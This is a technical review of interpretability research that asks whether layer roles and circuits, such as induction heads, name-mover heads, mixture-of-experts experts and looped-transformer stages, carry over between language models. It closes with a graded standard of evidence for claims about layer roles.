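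The improvement was small and uneven. Ng's figures imply that the average over the leaderboard's six benchmarks rose by about 1.1 points, to 44.75. Scores rose by about 3.6 points on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, and fell by about 1.7 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Ng chose the block using only mathematics questions and EQ-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge the emotions of people in a dialogue. The gains therefore don't come from choosing layers to fit the leaderboard's questions.

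Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeated the search on Qwen3.5 27B. He tried every possible block on 16 mathematics questions and 16 dialogues, along with thousands of more complicated arrangements. He then retested 397 of the best candidates on 120 mathematics questions and 139 dialogues. Only four of them offered the best available trade-off between accuracy and added layers:

| Repeated layers | Added layers, percent | Gain on mathematics | Gain on dialogues |
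|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | 4.7 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 7.8 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | 12.5 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

The gains in mathematics amount to about two or three more correct answers out of 120. Even these gains may be overstated, because Ng used the same questions to pick the four winners and to measure their gains. The best single block in the first search, layers 24 to 34, had gained 0.120 on mathematics, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, but it was not among the final four.

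The table also weakens Ng's earlier conclusion that the middle layers form multi-layer circuits that have to run as a whole. Ng based that conclusion on the Qwen2 experiment, where repeating a single layer almost never helped. In Qwen3.5, repeating layer 33 alone produced 94 percent of the largest gain on dialogues. Ng interprets this as a small core circuit around layers 30 to 34, but a benefit from repeating one layer is hardly evidence that several layers must work together.

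A higher score shows that a model can tolerate a second pass through some layers and that the extra computation can help on certain tests, but not what those layers normally do. Running a block twice adds something like its usual contribution to the residual stream a second time, which could make the model more confident in answers it already favored. Lad and colleagues found that repeating layers in the second half of a network had that effect. A useful control would be to double what the block adds without running it a second time.

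Ng argues that the repeated layers must work in a neutral space, because a layer can only process its own block's output if the output resembles the input. But middle layers should tolerate repetition whether or not they treat all languages alike, because neighboring ones usually change the residual stream only a little. Sun and colleagues could even shuffle them without ruining most results.

The two regions also match less closely than Ng suggests. All four winning blocks in Qwen3.5 lie between layers 26 and 34, about a quarter of the region from layer 10 to layer 45 where meaning outweighed language. Repeating other blocks in that larger region also helped in the first search, so the useful layers aren't limited to those in the winning blocks. But it is unclear why the most efficient blocks would all fall within those nine layers if a neutral representation were enough to make repetition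 worthwhile.

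## Do circuits sit at the same depth in different models?

Papers on circuits often identify a component by its position, such as head 9 in layer 9 of the smallest GPT-2. The position helps someone studying another model only if a head that does the same thing sits at a similar depth there. The best test case is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers understand it in detail in toy models and have found its main heads in much larger ones.

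### An induction circuit, step by step

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. A model with an induction circuit will give "Dursley" a high probability as the next token. In a transformer with two layers and no MLPs, a previous-token head in layer 1 adds information about "Mrs" to the vector for "Dursley". At the second "Mrs", the induction head in layer 2 uses that information to find "Dursley" and copy it.

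A single standard layer can't do this. A head scores each earlier position $j$ by the dot product of the current query with the key $k_j$, and in layer 1 that key contains nothing about the token before $j$. After the previous-token head has done its work, the key in layer 2 is roughly

$$k_j = W_K\,(e_j + P\,e_{j-1})$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, $P$ is the transformation the previous-token head applies, and $W_K$ is the matrix that computes the induction head's keys. If $W_K$ reads mostly the second term, the score is highest where the preceding token was A.

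*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that tests this account in two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with a perfect previous-token pattern recovered 99 percent of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65 percent, and matching two preceding tokens as well as one raised this to about 75 percent, so the account is less complete for that head.

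Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each head could mix a position's key with the key of the position before it:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. With this change, even a one-layer model became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed. The need for two layers comes from the way standard attention computes keys, not from the task itself.

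In a standard transformer, then, the circuit fixes only the order of its two heads. If a circuit has $s$ steps that each need a later layer than the last, a model with $L$ layers can arrange them in

$$\binom{L}{s} = \frac{L!}{s!\,(L-s)!}$$

ways. For two steps, that gives 1 arrangement in a two-layer model, 66 in a 12-layer model and 780 in a 40-layer model. Taken as evidence about relative depth, the toy model would put induction heads in the last layer of every network. (The two-layer model of facts had a similar problem, since its first layer was both "early" and "middle".)

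### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice in the input. During the repetition, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head can't meet this definition by favoring common phrases.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 decoders, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in all the ordinary models with more than one layer, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models became much better at using context. The difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information) and then stayed there. Ablations showed that the heads contribute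 to this ability in small models, but for the large ones the only evidence is that both changes happened at the same time.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports causal evidence from some newer models. Zeroing the induction heads of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on artificial token sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads did little harm. The paper also examines Qwen2.5 1.5B on ordinary sentences.

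The depth of these heads varies widely. The table lists the examples that Olsson and colleagues describe in their 40-layer model and two that Tom Lieberum found in public models.

| Model | What the head does | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-layer model | Copies repeated text | 21 | 0.53 |
| 40-layer model | Helps translate between languages | 7 | 0.18 |
| 40-layer model | Matches abstract patterns | 8 or 26 | 0.20 or 0.65 |
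| GPT-2 XL | Copies repeated text | 21 | 0.44 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Copies repeated text | 12 | 0.38 |

The paper lists the pattern-matching head in layer 8 in a table but in layer 26 in the text. All three heads in the 40-layer model also pass the test with random tokens. These are selected examples, so they don't show where most induction heads are, only that heads of the same type can be far apart within one model.

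Even the previous-token head is not essential. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This produces the same result and still requires an earlier head and a later one. It also requires position information in the residual stream, which the models that Olsson and colleagues trained did not have.

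### Five kinds of correspondence

Two models can therefore have "the same" circuit in one sense and not in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism may correspond across models:

| Correspondence | What the models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the component does | Both models have heads that copy repeated text |
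| Position | Its absolute or relative depth | The heads are halfway up in both |
| Development | When it appears in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Relation | How it interacts with other components | A previous-token head feeds the copying head in both |
| Configuration | Where it lies in the space of weights or activations | The heads' weights occupy the same region in both |

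Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four as additional ways to compare them. A head's number within its layer can't be used to compare circuits, because heads in a standard transformer are numbered arbitrarily.

He then tested position and development on a simple case, heads that attend to the previous token. The models were Pythias with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size, he used nine versions trained from different random seeds, which gave 36 models in all. If a claim about depth doesn't hold among these, it has little chance among models that also differ in architecture and data. (Whether such models are a fair sample of all language models is a separate question, which Trott also raises.)

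He gave each model ten English stories at 16 points in training and scored every head by the share of a token's attention that goes to the previous token, averaged over all the tokens in a sentence except the first. A head that puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1.

Strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in models of all four sizes. A single curve fitted to the highest previous-token score in each model at each point in training had an $R^2$ of 0.95. In larger models, previous-token heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

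The figure of 0.95 probably overstates how precisely the timing agrees. All the curves start low and end high, so one curve will explain much of the variation even if the models differ somewhat in timing. The checkpoints are also hundreds of steps apart around the point where the heads appear. The agreement is still much closer than any Trott found for depth.

In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. These versions had the same architecture and training data, so changing the random seed was enough to move the heads. But a one-layer shift is a sixth of the smallest model's depth, so it looks larger there than it would in an 80-layer model. Across model sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was lower on average in later layers.

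Trott's timing results held when he compared attention to the previous token with a head's attention to its own position, but his depth results changed. A claim about where these heads are therefore needs to include how they were measured. He measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment doesn't show that they have the same function in every model.

### When another head takes over

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows whole circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The best understood of its four tasks is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word.

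At many points in training, they scored every connection in the network by estimating how much corrupting it would lower the model's performance. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 percent of that performance. In Pythia 160M, the resulting circuit has three steps. Induction heads provide information about the repeated name. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) use this information to steer later heads away from that name. Finally, name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

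The heads that filled these roles changed during training. In Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers numbered from 0, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion. Successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", changed in a similar way. The main one, in layer 5, lost this behavior late in training while a head in layer 11 showed more of it. The strongest successor behavior moved from the middle of the network toward the last layer within a single model.

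Meanwhile, the three steps remained stable. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type, wherever those heads were. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the answer. It didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles, and the results were similar in Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters. But when the share is only 50 percent, heads that the account doesn't cover could produce the other half of the effect.

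The circuits also differed between models. Heads that detect repeated tokens were part of the circuits in larger Pythia models but not in Pythia 160M. Copy-suppression heads helped in Pythia but lowered the correct name's logit in the circuit originally found in GPT-2. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads share each role in a larger model. If so, it makes less sense to ask which layer performs a role in larger models, because the role may be spread over several layers.

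All this evidence comes from simple tasks and one family of models trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### One task, several circuits

Even within one model, a task may not have a single circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the same name task. They started from the heads that affect the answer and worked backward to find which earlier components made each head attend where it did. They treated what one component writes for another to read as a signal, so they could compare the signals as well as the components.

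In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters based on whether the right answer was the first or second name mentioned. In Pythia 160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, they formed many smaller clusters based on the wording of the prompt.

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small copies the right name in both kinds of prompt, but the signals that guide it differ. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, this cue doesn't help, and the head receives more general signals about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 Small had descriptions that passed a statistical test of fit. But the difference between the clusters doesn't depend on the descriptions.

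Franco and colleagues also tested mGPT, a multilingual model, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. It reused components across the four languages, but many of the signals were specific to one language. Two languages can therefore share heads in the middle of a model without sharing all the information those heads read. This is another reason not to treat shared components as proof of a language-neutral space.

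### Specialized heads in GPT-2

In the smallest GPT-2, general and specialized heads may at least be arranged in some order. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, mapped 12 tasks in the model's 12 layers, including the name task, subject-verb agreement, countries and their capitals, and choosing a later year. They reworded each prompt several times, looked for what the versions' gradients had in common, and compared the results across tasks.

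Nine heads in layers 0 to 2 were important for most of the tasks. Heads that specialized in one task or a family of related tasks were in layers 7 to 11. Almost none of the heads in layers 3 to 6 belonged to either group.

Zhang and colleagues tested the groups by restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with each one and measuring how much the right answer's logit rose relative to a wrong answer's. The nine general heads raised this difference on all 12 tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51. The group specialized for the name task raised it by 0.67 on that task and did not raise it on any other task. Most of the heads in this specialized group also belong to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

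Other components were less specialized. Two heads assigned to comparing numbers raised scores on the two number tasks by 0.32 and 0.40. The paper's table also shows significant drops on four of the other ten tasks, including one of 0.50 on the name task, although the text reports no notable effect on those ten. Two components assigned to subject-verb agreement raised scores on the two tests of gendered language by 0.95 and 2.20, more than they improved agreement itself.

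This map shows where the parts specific to one task or family are, but a model can also use other parts to perform the task. The circuit for the name task also depends on induction heads, which are not in the specialized group because they are useful for many tasks. A circuit can therefore run through most of the network even if only its last steps count as specialized. The middle of the map is empty because no head there met the criteria for a label, and heads there could still be part of a circuit.

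The pattern also doesn't fix the heads' depth in other models. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M both have 12 layers, but GPT-2 Small has name movers in layer 9, while Pythia 160M had one in layer 4 for part of its training. Citations can make such positions seem more settled than they are. Zhang and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for the claim that induction heads are concentrated in early layers, and Trott cites the same work for the claim that they tend to be in similar relative positions. But in Lieberum's replication, published with that work, the induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were mostly from the middle layers onward.

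### What carries over from a toy model

Claims about what a circuit does have carried over best to new models. Text often repeats itself, so training to predict the next token favors induction in almost any language model, and standard attention can implement it with at least two layers. Claims about order also carry over when one step needs the result of another, because a layer can't use the output of a later layer. But a larger model may not use the same steps as the toy model, as GPT-2's other mechanism shows.

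Claims about timing depend more on how developers train the model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. It finds that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. Natural text may behave differently, because useful repetitions are often close together, but the result is still a reason to be careful about applying Pythia's timing to models trained on much longer contexts.

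Depth carries over between models less well than other properties of a circuit, because neither the task nor the architecture determines how many unrelated layers come before, between or after the circuit's parts. A given circuit therefore doesn't reliably sit at the same relative depth in different models, even among small Pythia models that differ mainly in their random seeds. There may still be a loose tendency for previous-token heads to be less common in later layers and specialized heads to be more common there, but these studies don't test this tendency in the largest current models.

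A researcher can find induction heads in a new model without knowing which layers to look in. They can give the model a random sequence twice, score every head in every layer, and then ablate the highest-scoring heads to see whether the model still continues the pattern.

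## Do layer roles carry over to other architectures?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models in which every token passes through each layer once and each layer uses the same weights for every token. Two newer designs work differently. Mixture-of-experts models send different tokens through different parts of a layer, and recurrent-depth models run the same layers several times. In either design, a single layer may have more than one role.

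### When tokens take different paths

In a mixture-of-experts layer, many smaller MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. If expert $E_i$ gets the weight $g_i$, the layer adds

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

to the residual stream, with $g_i = 0$ for every expert that the router leaves out. Qwen3 30B runs 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, and DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256. Two tokens can therefore pass through entirely different MLP weights at the same layer, though they still share its attention weights. "The MLP in layer 12 recalls facts" could be true of a few experts and false of the rest.

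Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tried to label every expert in eight layers of OLMoE 1B-7B and in three layers each of ERNIE 4.5 21B and Qwen3 30B. For each expert, they looked for texts in which it adds an especially long vector to the residual stream. The router's weight alone isn't enough, because an expert can run and still output almost nothing. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash 20 of these texts, along with the tokens that the expert promotes under the logit lens, and had it write a one-sentence label.

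The same language model then tested the label on ten new texts that activated the expert and ten that activated other experts in the layer. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

The labels suggested what Herbst and colleagues call a loose hierarchy: early experts put words together, middle ones handle syntax, deeper ones supply domain knowledge and late ones enforce formatting. These are their main examples, with layers numbered from 0:

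| Role | Model and layer | What the expert responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Word formation | OLMoE, layer 1 | Chemical endings, such as "amine" in "glutamine" |
| Syntax | ERNIE, layer 15 | Conjunctions, such as "and" |
| Domain knowledge | OLMoE, layer 4 | Patents and legal documents |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15 | Unclosed brackets in LaTeX |

The examples don't follow the hierarchy very well. OLMoE has 16 layers and ERNIE has 28, so the patent expert is at a much shallower relative depth than the conjunction expert. Another OLMoE expert, in layer 14, specializes in the rules of role-playing games, which looks more like domain knowledge than formatting. A count of each role at each layer would be better evidence than selected examples.

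The labels themselves have more support. Herbst and colleagues tested 30 OLMoE experts by having Gemini write sentences for each one, with one word that should activate the expert and another that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" should activate the expert, which should then raise the logit of "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the promoted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the expert 80 percent of the time.

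The router's choices fit the labels, but ranking in the top eight adds little evidence. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and raises the logit at all will rank in the top eight. The test also didn't remove any experts, so it doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on them.

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialization without using labels. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared the clusters each expert promotes with the average for its layer. Specialization rose sharply in the late layers, most of all with 5,000 narrow clusters. They infer that late experts perform narrow tasks. Part of this result comes from the measure, because finer clusters tend to give higher scores. Suppose a layer promotes "bee" and "wasp" equally often, and one expert promotes only "bee". The expert looks average if both words belong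 to an insect cluster, but specialized if each has its own cluster. The logit lens also works poorly in early layers, which may exaggerate the rise.

### Two mixture-of-experts models, two patterns

Even if individual experts have clear roles, models may arrange them differently. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of expert specialization, recorded which experts five models used for text from seven domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. In Qwen3 235B, most domains used similar experts in the first layer, different ones in the middle layer and similar ones again in the last. Medicine overlapped little with the other domains from the start. In DeepSeek-R1, the domains began with a similarity above 0.9, then became less and less similar and were furthest apart in the last layer.

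The comparison is rough because it covers three layers per model and represents each domain by only one or two datasets. Differences in question format could be mistaken for differences in subject. The comparison also shows only where the router sends tokens, not what the experts do with them.

Wang and colleagues also draw a conclusion about reasoning from two versions of Qwen3 30B. The table shows their specialization score, which is 0 when a domain uses all the experts in a layer equally.

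| Version | Layer | Mathematics | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Instruct | 24 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Instruct | 47 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Thinking | 0 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Thinking | 24 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Thinking | 47 | 0.31 | 1.90 | 0.81 |

They conclude that training on written reasoning turns the last layers into a specialized reasoning engine. However, specialization rises sharply in the last layers only in medicine. In mathematics, where one would most expect such a rise, the last layer of the Thinking version is less specialized than both its own middle layer and the last layer of the Instruct version.

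Some differences between models may come from how developers train the router. Developers usually train it to spread tokens evenly, so that no expert goes unused. If they enforce this within each text, a German text has to use all the experts, and none can specialize in German. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages. Balancing across more texts let experts specialize while still keeping the load even, and the choice of balancing method mattered much less. Their default model has only one layer, so the experiment can't show how specialization changes with depth. But it suggests that two models with the same architecture could have experts with quite different degrees of specialization.

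### What "late" means when layers repeat

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, apply a block of layers to its own output. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, explains the appeal: a model can compute more without a proportional increase in size. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call each run of a layer a virtual layer. If a model runs a block of $k$ layers $R$ times, the relative depth of layer $i$ in loop $r$ is

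$$\frac{(r-1)k + i}{Rk}$$

In a model that loops four layers eight times, layer 1 first runs at a relative depth of 0.03 and last runs at 0.91. Layer 4 first runs at 0.13. A "late" layer can therefore mean one near the end of the block or one running in a late loop, and these can be different layers.

Blayney and colleagues compared four looped models with ordinary ones. They tracked how widely each layer spreads its attention, how well a probe could read answers to science questions, and how accurate the logit lens was. In Ouro 1.4B, a model trained with loops from the start, the attention pattern in each loop resembled that of a full pass through Llama. The logit lens became more accurate toward the end of the block, and then the early layers of the next loop turned the vectors back into a form less like a prediction. By these measures, a layer's role in Ouro depends more on its place in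 the block than on its depth in the whole computation.

Probe accuracy also depends on the number of completed loops. In another model, Huginn, the probe became much more accurate over the first ten or so loops, although every loop used the same weights.

A retrofitted Llama, which loops the middle layers of an ordinary Llama, also repeated the stages found in the original model. This is weaker evidence that looping leads to such stages, because the retrofitted model could have kept them from the original.

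In three of the four models, the vectors soon nearly stopped changing from one loop to the next. If $S$ stands for the whole block, they approached a point where

$$S(h) = h$$

Each layer still changes the vector, but the changes cancel out by the end of the loop. Once this happens, another loop cannot change the answer. Skipping that extra loop would therefore make the late computation look useless, while deleting the layers would remove them from every loop, including those the model needs.

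Ouro never reached such a point, and its stages drifted when it ran more loops than in training. To test whether stability was the reason, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed in how much of the residual stream carries over to the next loop. Leaving out the rest of the computation, the update is

$$h_{t+1} = \rho\,h_t + e$$

where $e$ comes from the input. If $e$ is 3, a $\rho$ of 0.25 makes $h$ settle at 4, while a $\rho$ of 1 makes it grow by 3 every time. The models trained with at most 16 loops, and the researchers then ran them for up to 128. With $\rho$ at 0.25 the stages stayed the same. With $\rho$ at 1 they drifted, and the model predicted text less well. A claim about a layer in an unstable looped model may thus hold for 8 loops and fail for 40.

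### One set of weights, two roles

In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) show that even the same layer can do different things in different runs. They trained a four-layer transformer on hard Sudokus and, separately, on mazes. The model keeps two sets of vectors, L and H, and uses the same four layers to update both. Only the L updates receive the puzzle. With six updates per cycle and up to 16 cycles, the model can perform 384 layer computations in total.

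When Shen and colleagues decoded the two sets, H always gave a complete solution, though sometimes a wrong one, while L left some cells undecided. The L updates also attended more to nearby cells, at every layer and on both tasks. When both kinds of update received the puzzle, this division of roles nearly disappeared, and the average share of Sudokus solved fell from about 59 to 51.5 percent. Adding a temporary token to indicate which set the model was updating raised the share back to 58 percent. So the model needed some way to distinguish the two kinds of update, but not separate weights for the two roles.

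Attending to errors seemed to be a role of the deeper layers. On Sudoku, L updates paid extra attention to cells that broke the rules, such as a repeated 7 in a row, but only in the last two layers. This remained true after correcting for L's general tendency to attend to nearby cells. On mazes, extra attention to wrong cells was also highest in the last layer. That would have looked like a replication without the same correction, which made the effect disappear.

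The two tests differed, though, in what counted as a wrong cell. In the Sudoku test, a wrong cell clashed with another cell, whereas in the maze test it only differed from the correct solution. A detour can be a valid path, so the model may have had no error to detect. The result still shows that a role found in the deep layers on one task may not appear on another, even with the same architecture. Both tasks are small grid puzzles, and it is unclear whether language models develop a similar split.

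### Changes to the residual stream

Huginn's attention pattern didn't match that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues knew of. They suspect this is because Huginn normalizes the residual stream at every layer, which prevents the huge first-token vectors that many decoders develop. Removing the MLP that produces those vectors in an ordinary model also disrupted the usual stages, which supports their explanation. But Ouro also normalizes its residual stream and still resembles Llama, so if normalization is the cause, the details of how it is done must matter.

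Parcae, the remaining looped model, had stages like those of a version trained to run its block only once. The stages in both versions differed from those in older language models, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to architectural changes other than looping, such as extra embeddings that feed into attention. Since even the version without repeated loops differed, this result counts against the claim that all models share the same stages.

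### Hybrids of attention and state-space layers

Hybrid models combine attention with layers that need less compute, such as Mamba's. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025), these hybrids do better than attention-only models on long texts and better than pure state-space models at recall.

*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of a layer's importance: how much the loss rises when a model skips the layer, and how much the layer's weights change during fine-tuning. In transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, skipping early layers raised the loss most, while fine-tuning changed the late layers most. In most of the Mamba models, the two rankings tended to agree, but in Mamba 790M, skipping layers near either end did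 the most harm, while fine-tuning changed the middle layers most. The contrast between transformers and Mamba models weakened with size, and the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero in Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon-Mamba 7B.

In Zamba2 2.7B, a hybrid model, attention blocks made up 17 percent of the layers. They accounted for 36 percent of the weight changes but only 10 percent of the harm from skipping layers. Two blocks at almost the same depth can therefore matter in different ways because their types differ.

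Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each type of component from two small hybrid models. Qwen3.5 0.8B has six layers with full attention and 18 with linear attention, which takes less compute and keeps a running summary. Removing the linear-attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 268,337, while removing the full-attention layers raised it to 625.

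This comparison is uneven because there are three times as many linear layers as full-attention layers, and the linear layers include the first layer. Removing six layers at random gave an average perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, but almost all of this came from one trial that removed the first layer. The other four trials averaged 350, which is less than the 625 from removing full attention.

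Falcon-H1 0.5B allows a fairer test because each of its 36 blocks contains both attention and a state-space part. Removing the state-space parts raised perplexity from 5.6 to 295, while removing attention raised it to 17.7. However, removing either reduced MMLU accuracy to about chance.

Attention looks more important in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), which steered models by changing their activations one layer at a time. In both hybrids tested, steering worked mainly through attention. The two findings are compatible because the part where a change most affects the output need not be the part the model most depends on, as fact editing had already shown. In a pure Mamba model, the middle layers played a significant role in recalling stored facts, so the link between middle layers and factual recall may extend beyond transformers. These studies did not test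 whether hybrids process grammar before meaning, or whether their circuits sit at similar depths to those in transformers.

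## What evidence should a claim about layer roles have to meet?

Results about layer roles have varied with the model family, random seed, task and scoring method, so a clear result in one or two models is not enough to support a claim about unstudied models. How much more evidence the claim needs depends on which models it is meant to cover and how people will use it.

### A sample nobody drew

Trott treats the choice of models as a sampling problem. Researchers who study the human mind can't test everyone, so they test a sample and draw conclusions about a population. This works only if the sample resembles the population, and such research has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialized countries. Interpretability researchers also study a sample, and a change in a model's architecture, starting parameters or training data could change the mechanisms it learns.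 But nobody has defined the population of models, and the available ones are not a random sample. Companies and research groups mostly released them for their own commercial or scientific reasons.

A claim about layer roles has to specify which models it covers. "Early layers handle syntax" leaves readers to guess, whereas "induction heads form in decoders with at least two layers" gives the type of model and its minimum depth. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the vast majority of research in the field has covered just three broad kinds of model, including image models, and lists whether conclusions transfer between kinds as an open question.

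Trott answers several objections, including that interpretability may only aim to describe single models, as a biographer describes a single person. Trott agrees that generalization would then not matter, but points out that the field has long hoped to find circuits that many models share. Without them, researchers would have to start again with every important new model. This is a fair description of the field's goals, but the objection still seems right for someone who only has to understand one deployed model.

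Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in any model, so nobody will need to generalize. Trott replies that a theory of which models resemble each other, and in what respects, would still be a sign of progress. Researchers would also need it to make sense of the many results these tools would produce. These are reasons to value the theory scientifically, but the practical need for it might still disappear if the tools were reliable enough.

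### Could automated tools replace general rules?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were indirect object identification (the name task), arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They scored a circuit $C$ by how much of the full model's behavior it preserves when everything outside it is ablated:

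$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer that would be right for an altered prompt, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, and 3 for the circuit, then $f$ is 0.75. One of the two overall scores is the average distance of $f$ from 1 across circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

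Random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75, while the best method on average, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.00 to 0.22. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters instead of patching connections one at a time. Automated methods can find circuits that behave like the full model, at least on short tasks.

The methods may still not find the circuit the model uses. Mueller and colleagues also tested them on a small model trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the same version of EAP-IG scored 0.71. Patching every connection exactly scored 0.28, although it had been the best method for the name task in GPT-2 Small.

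Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether EAP-IG finds the same circuit twice. They resampled the prompts 100 times, with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They then compared the circuits' sets of connections, $E_i$ and $E_j$, with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|E_i \cap E_j|}{|E_i \cup E_j|}$$

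Resampling the prompts with replacement gave an average overlap index of 0.561, with less stable results in Llama than in GPT-2. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72 percent of their connections. The index was 0.790 for new prompts from the same source and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling may have given the lowest figure partly because it leaves out about 37 percent of the original prompts and repeats others.

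The settings mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two configurations of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the task of choosing a later year, and the two shared only about three. On the name task, however, this model's circuits disagreed with the full model on roughly 70 to 80 percent of prompts. Because those circuits were poor, their instability is weak evidence about whether good circuits are unstable.

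Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an effect across prompts was often close to half its average. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Automated tools make new models easier to check, but their output is not yet reliable enough to replace general knowledge about models.

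### A graded standard

A claim about layer roles should meet more requirements as it becomes broader and as more depends on it.

| Requirement | Error it prevents | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the sense of "role" | Treating readable information as computed or used | Always |
| Report relative depth with uncertainty | Treating the best of several similar layers as the location | Any claim about depth |
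| Use a control | Crediting a layer with something random labels or components would also show | Any claim offered as a finding |
| Vary prompts and, where possible, seeds | Mistaking a quirk of one wording or training run for a stable property | Any claim beyond the prompts or training run tested |
| Confirm with an intervention | Assuming that the model uses what a probe can read | Claims about what the model computes or depends on |
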